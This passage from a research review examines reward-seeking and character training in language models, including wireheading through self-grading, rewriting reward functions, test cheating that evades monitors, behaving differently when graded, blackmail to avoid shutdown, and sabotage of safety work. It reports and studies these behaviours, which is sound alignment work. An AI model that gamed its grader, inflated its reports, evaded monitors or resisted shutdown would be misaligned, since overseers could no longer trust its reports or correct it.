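How often a model cheats may depend a lot on the setting. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. But nostalgebraist (2026) writes in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that he uses Sol almost every day to discuss and write software, and isn't sure he has ever seen it cheat.

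The pseudonymous author distinguishes fixed reflexes from flexible pursuit of reward. His example of a reflex is the mannered writing style of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which he suspects once pleased an automatic judge. If you tell Fable that the style annoys you, it can explain exactly why it doesn't work on you, but it keeps writing that way. A model trying to please you would stop. He thinks most of the annoying behaviour people meet in everyday use is reflexive, and that models pursue reward flexibly mainly when a task looks as if someone will grade it.

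He presents this as a hypothesis to test. In the comments, a co-author of the study by Højmark and colleagues objects that many people do see models cheat in everyday programming. Another reader suspects that cheating depends on how long a model works unsupervised. He sees far more of it in long unsupervised runs, which are common in training, than in work he supervises closely.

A third reader suggests that everyday helpfulness may also come from graded training, but with graders too complex for the model to predict. The easiest way to score well may then be to do what the user actually wants. On this account, a model could be considerate in conversation and ruthless in a test because both score well, and its consideration would end once it learned to predict the grader.

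In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### Models that grade themselves

A system that pursues reward might eventually try to take control of it. Carson Denison and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained language models on a series of tasks that were open to cheating, beginning with simple flattery. In a small proportion of cases, the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do.

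In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) gave language models control of their own reward from the start. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement that produces a reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. The paper's question matters in practice because developers increasingly ask models to judge their own work.

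Suppose a model grades each of its answers from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward. If it always awards itself a 1, it earns 1/(1 − γ) in total, where γ again sets how much later rewards count. If it grades itself honestly for one round, and its honest grades average at most r, which is less than 1, then it earns at most

$$r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

When a model whose honest grades average r answers honestly, it scores on average at least 1 − r below what it could have had. If its honest grades average 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8 per honest answer on average.

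Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did simple arithmetic or summarised news articles in one sentence. The researchers compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
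| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade |

When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the outside score for those summaries was only about 0.05. In the control condition, the outside score was about 0.20.

Models also overrated their summaries when they had nothing to gain by it. With an outside score as the reward, their grades were about 0.55 too high on average. When their own grades set the reward, they were about 0.92 too high. By this comparison, the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation, and the rest looks like ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, perhaps because the right answer is clearer.

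A model that sets its own reward can give itself a 1 whatever it writes, so the reward favours neither good answers nor bad ones. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic and still got about three-quarters of the sums right.

These models may not have been seeking reward in the sense that matters here. They could get it just by having a habit of writing a high number after every answer, similar to the habit one of Tennant and colleagues' models had of choosing "action2". Africa and Ting didn't test whether the models understood what the number was for. They warn that a more capable model might understand, and might inflate its grades to influence decisions about its deployment even if the grades had no effect on its reward.

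### How to test a helper for concern

None of these studies measured concern for other people. When a model sided with users in the coding tests, it was following the style of quotation marks they supposedly preferred, which could be obedience rather than kindness. Broken Promises comes closer, because keeping a promise usually looks considerate. The late checkpoint's apparent consideration depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, and a helper's kindness might too.

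Researchers could adapt the method to find out. Suppose the charity makes four copies of its helper and gives each a different pair of beliefs about people with risky investment plans. It then counts how often each copy gives a frank warning. The results might be:

| | Grader rewards frankness | Grader rewards encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Frankness does people good | 95% | 40% |
| Encouragement does people good | 80% | 10% |

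We find the grader's influence by comparing the columns, which average 87.5 and 25 per cent, a difference of 62.5 points. We find the influence of people's good by comparing the rows, which average 67.5 and 45 per cent, a difference of 22.5 points. This helper would have some of the structure of concern for people, but much more of the structure of reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues' two-copy design corresponds to only two of these cells, where the grader and the other party disagree. Here the gap between them would be 80 − 40 = 40 points, which equals the grader's influence minus the influence of people's good. A gap of zero could therefore mean that the helper ignores both or that it cares about both equally. All four copies are needed to distinguish a helper with no concern for people from one whose concern for people is weaker than the grader's influence.

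Even then, the charity's documents would have to convince the helper that nobody was checking whether it did people good. Otherwise, the helper might respond to what does people good only because it expects some other grader, such as a safety monitor, to check for that.

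## Does good character taught first survive later training on faulty rewards?

The charity could teach its helper what a good adviser is like before it collects any ratings. By the time the man asked about the restaurant, the helper might already care whether he kept his savings, and a few faulty ratings might do little damage. AI companies do something like this, called *character training*. They write down the values and conduct they want, often in a document known as a *constitution*, and train the model on documents, examples and rewards based on what they wrote.

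People who teach a model good character have a hope much like Aristotle's, that someone who begins by practising good conduct will come to choose it for its own sake. But after teaching a model its character, a company usually then trains it to write code and solve problems, and some of the rewards in that training will be faulty.

### How developers teach a character

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave character training to gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. They used three stages:

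1. **Documents.** The model learned to predict invented texts that described the constitution's rules in various settings. Højmark and colleagues used the same technique to change what models believed about graders.
2. **Examples.** The original model answered questions with the constitution in front of it. The researchers kept the answers and reasoning that fitted the constitution, then trained the model to produce them without seeing it.
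3. **Rewards from a judge.** The model answered more questions of this kind. Another language model checked each answer against the constitution, and reinforcement learning made the approved answers more likely.

Developers call the document stage *midtraining* when it comes between a model's first training on text and its training as an assistant. It might help because several motives can earn the same reward, and what a network has already learned affects which one it acquires.

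*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work that year. Others read about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. In test cases where the two choices differed, the version of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) that had read about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. The version that had read about dispatchers choosing the cheapest crew did the same 92 per cent of the time.

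So the same examples produced opposite motives, depending on what the model had read first. The charter is loosely egalitarian, so this experiment is more relevant to concern for others than most.

### Evidence that good character spreads

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant did the right thing. This reduced its rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

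They found it more efficient to train on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. With 3 million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of one), the model did as well as it had with about 85 million tokens of the original dilemmas. The conversations gave the model no practice at resisting temptation, so it seems to have learned something more general. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't aimed at blackmail.

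Others have also found that giving models reasons helps. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that small models carried a behaviour over to new situations better when they had trained on the reason for it. One such behaviour was expressing concern for animals. Khursheed and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues (2026), who found that a model was less likely to reinterpret its rules to excuse breaking them if its constitution explained the values behind the rules.

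Rewarding good conduct in some situations can also improve it in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's ordinary reinforcement learning with invented conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and good conduct and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. In another run, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including one that measures whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks.

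The conversations alone didn't produce this effect. When the researchers kept them but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests checked. Training the model for the traits made it a little more cautious. It refused 2.7 per cent of everyday requests, compared with 1.5 per cent for the comparison model, but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

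Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained a model with the beneficial traits to give bad medical advice. Its advice got worse, but its average score on three broader tests of alignment fell by only about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's fell by about 0.36. However, the comparison model had not yet been through this reinforcement learning, so a long course of ordinary training might have protected the first model just as well.

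None of this shows what happens when later rewards oppose the character. The improvements that Kutasov and colleagues measured lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, which is also a goal of the constitution. They don't believe their methods would reduce the risk that a model learns to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. Their tests also cover only some kinds of misconduct. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other scenarios in which frontier models sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

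### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues tested the case that Kutasov's team had set aside. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses, and favour America. The original model did not already have the last two preferences, so they made it easy to see whether the character training had worked. The constitutions differed in the reason they gave for the rules:

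| Constitution | Reason for avoiding harm |
|---|---|
| Bare rules | None |
| Assigned rules | The constitution assigns this rule to the model |
| Value-grounded rules | America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI |

After the three stages of character training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and American companies. They also gave fewer harmful answers than the original gpt-oss-20b and cheated less on short written tasks, but they did not cheat less on a software engineering test.

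The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward models for answering harmful requests that contained a stylistic trigger and penalise them for answering harmful requests without it. Before this training, the original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8 per cent of new requests with the trigger. After 60 steps, it gave them to 82 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the character-trained models. By 120 steps, the character-trained models had roughly caught up.

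So character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it, and the rule against harm may have contributed little to the delay. When Khursheed and colleagues trained a model on a constitution without that rule, it learned to give harmful answers about as slowly as the others.

Continuing to reward models for following the constitution helped somewhat. In one arrangement, the judge kept rewarding this on some of the requests without the trigger, while harmful answers to requests with the trigger still earned reward. By step 120, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 65 per cent of requests with the trigger. They had apparently learned to behave differently depending on whether the judge was checking for harm.

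The character-trained models could still recall their rules, but before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, their written reasoning argued that the rules did not apply, for instance because a weapon was small or a crime wasn't lethal. The original model's reasoning did this before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often offered no justification. Khursheed and colleagues call such arguments *motivated reasoning*, meaning that the model argues towards a conclusion it is already inclined to reach. Reminding the models of their constitution left their refusal rate far below its earlier level.

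The reason given for the rules made little difference. Models trained on each of the three constitutions became about equally harmful and made similar excuses. Kutasov's and Li's teams were mainly testing whether reasons help a model apply its values in new situations, which could explain the apparent conflict with their findings. Reasons could help with that and still give little protection against a reward for breaking the rules.

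In the value-grounded constitution, avoiding harm is a way of serving America. None of the three constitutions bases the rule on concern for whoever would suffer the harm, so the experiment doesn't show how an altruistic constitution would fare. It also used a single small model, with one character-training run per constitution.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models in coding environments where they could pass tests by cheating. On one set of impossible tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, even when the judge kept rewarding them for following the constitution in separate conversations. On one of the two coding tests, automatic monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

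Khursheed and colleagues cite a related result by Colognese and Ward (2026), who taught some models to disapprove of cheating and then rewarded them for cheating. Those that learned to cheat showed more motivated reasoning and left more of their cheating unmentioned in their reasoning.

But much of the taught character survived in situations unlike the later training. In one writing task, the model has to write a thank-you note and is told that its score depends on how often phrases like "grateful" appear. After both had learned to cheat at coding, the character-trained models still cheated on such tasks about half as often as the original model. Training on harmful answers made the original model lie more in an honesty test but barely affected the character-trained ones.

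The taste in cheese also mostly survived. The preference for America often faded, even under further training that did not oppose it. This is a problem for the value-grounded constitution, because its other rules were supposed to be based on that preference.

### How little bad training it takes

Khursheed and colleagues describe their rewards as deliberately artificial. Half the requests in each round contained the trigger, and every coding environment was open to cheating. A company's faulty rewards would presumably be much rarer.

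Baines and colleagues found that a few faulty examples can largely undo what a model learned earlier. They repeated the dispatcher experiment but replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the assistant chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model that had first read 190 million tokens of charter documents and ordinary text then followed the charter 13 per cent of the time instead of 90. Similarly, after 164 examples that favoured the charter, the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time instead of 92.

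This is less surprising given that the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives, so they couldn't favour either. Only the 164 conflicting examples distinguished between the charter and the price, and they all favoured the same one. This also applies to the charity's ten bad ratings.

These models learned from examples, whereas the charity's helper learns from rewards. When Baines and colleagues trained with rewards instead, reading about the charter had less effect, even without conflicting cases. In one model, it raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after training on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Both motives earned full reward, so this resembles the zero-gap case, where the toy model predicts no push either way. Yet the models came to favour the cheapest crew by a small majority, perhaps because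 comparing prices is easier than applying a charter. Versions that wrote out their reasoning often used the charter to narrow their options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

A model's character can also fade when later training has nothing to do with it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that character may drift because reinforcement learning data differ so much from the data the model first learned from. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2026) tested this with three copies of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

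On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as we would expect. When they had to act as agents, they behaved about equally well. Both kinds of document seemed to help a little in conversation. On a benchmark of sustained concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. Korbak's team suggest that reading about alignment, whether the AIs were good or bad, may have made it more salient. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which supplied the documents, argues that tendencies acquired early may be hard to overwrite, but these evidently weren't. However, they came from documents about fictional AIs, without the examples and rewards that Kutasov's team added.

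The studies look more consistent when we compare the later training in each:

| Study | Later training | Effect on the character |
|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Rewards for harmlessness | It lasted |
| OpenAI | Rewards for mathematics, coding and reasoning | Little of it remained outside questions like those in the documents |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Examples of bad medical advice | Medical advice got worse, but other conduct suffered much less |
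| Baines and colleagues | Examples, 2 per cent of which opposed the charter | The model usually chose against the charter but still endorsed it in conversation |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Frequent rewards for breaking a rule | The models broke the rule where that earned reward and kept part of their character elsewhere |

A taught character survives best when later training supports it, and can weaken quickly in the specific trait that later training opposes. The studies also differed in model and amount of character training, so the table can't show how much each matters.

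### When cheating spreads

Training that rewards bad conduct in one setting can also lead a model to misbehave in others. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught models about reward hacks and then trained them in environments where those hacks worked. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the models reliably learned to exploit the rewards. At about the same point in training, the models began to misbehave in other ways, including by trying to sabotage safety work.

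One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of people and AIs, and later training selects among them. Rewarding a model for cheating the people it works for may strengthen whatever makes it act like a cheat in general. This could also explain why rewarding good conduct in conversations about health improved conduct elsewhere.

If so, it might help to change what cheating implies about the model. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the hack is allowed, or even ask for it, and drop that instruction afterwards. The charity could tell its helper during training to please every reader whatever the consequences. The helper would then be following instructions when it encouraged the man to invest, which might do less to teach it that it is the sort of adviser who betrays people. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that an instruction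 like this reduced the spread from reward hacking to other misconduct.

Later work found that inoculation prompting can still lead models to generalise in undesirable ways (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026, cited by Højmark and colleagues). Using documents to teach a model that reward hacking is allowed doesn't seem to be a good substitute for an instruction that allows it. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent the wider misconduct once a model had learned to hack. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards could raise or lower how often it hacked.

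The charity would also have to foresee the hack, because permission to please readers wouldn't cover editing the file of ratings. If the charity could recognise every case of cheating, it might do better to correct the rewards. *Steering RL Training* compares several interventions and finds that a monitor with access to the truth could stop reward hacking without making the model worse at its task. The charity has no such monitor, since it would otherwise have corrected its ten bad ratings already.

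Misconduct doesn't always spread, either. Khursheed and colleagues found almost no flagrant misalignment after either kind of opposing training, though every model took harmful actions somewhat more often when it acted as an agent. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes a description of a model that took misaligned actions without ever adopting a misaligned persona in its reasoning.

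### Lost values or reward-seeking?

When a character-trained model learns to break its rules, we might conclude that it never cared about anything except reward. But at least three different changes could produce the same harmful answers, and they lead to different predictions:

| What the training produced | Requests with the trigger | Situations unlike the training | If the model comes to believe that graders now reward refusing |
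|---|---|---|---|
| General loss of values | Harmful answers | Bad conduct | Harmful answers continue |
| Reward-seeking | Harmful answers | Whatever it expects graders to reward | It refuses |
| An exception to its values | Harmful answers | Mostly good conduct | Harmful answers continue |

Khursheed's results count against a general loss of values. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, but this is weak evidence because training penalised answering them. The models also kept some of their earlier character in the results for lying and for the written tasks. This is better evidence, because the harmful-answer training didn't reward honesty and the coding training didn't reward integrity in thank-you notes.

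The excuses are inconclusive evidence for an exception. In them, the models appeal to their own rules and read them narrowly, but the second stage of character training had taught these models to discuss the constitution before answering. They might have kept that habit while something else determined what they did.

In the dispatcher experiment, another aim seems to have outweighed the charter. Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew cost. The model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing that crew as its price rose, while the model whose training included the 164 conflicting examples chose it less and less. The second model had learned to choose as if money mattered. But the crew's price is part of the task, so giving weight to it isn't the same as giving weight to a grader.

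Both versions still endorsed the charter in conversation at about the same rate, but this isn't reassuring, because conversational tests can miss reward-seeking. Qi and colleagues (2026), whom Baines and colleagues cite, deliberately trained a reward-seeking model that took destructive actions to earn reward. It looked the same as an ordinary model in conversational tests.

The misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed looks more like a general loss of values than reward-seeking, since it went well beyond the hacks that earned reward. But a reward-seeker might also sabotage safety work if it expected that work to interfere with its reward.

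The clearest evidence that faulty rewards can produce reward-seeking comes from Højmark and colleagues, who found that gpt-oss-120b responded much more to a grader's preferences after it had learned to cheat. However, that model had not first been through this kind of character training. The character-training studies show that faulty training can override a taught value where the two conflict, often while leaving other parts of the character in place. But they did not test how models respond to changed beliefs about graders, so they don't show whether the models became reward-seekers.

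Researchers could find out by combining the two methods. They could take one of Khursheed's models after it has learned to give harmful answers, make two copies, and give them opposite beliefs about whether graders reward refusing requests that contain the trigger. If only the copy that expects a reward for refusing starts to refuse, the model was following its beliefs about the grader. If both keep answering, the model has probably learned an exception or a habit, and developers would have some reason to hope that training on corrected rewards would remove that behaviour.
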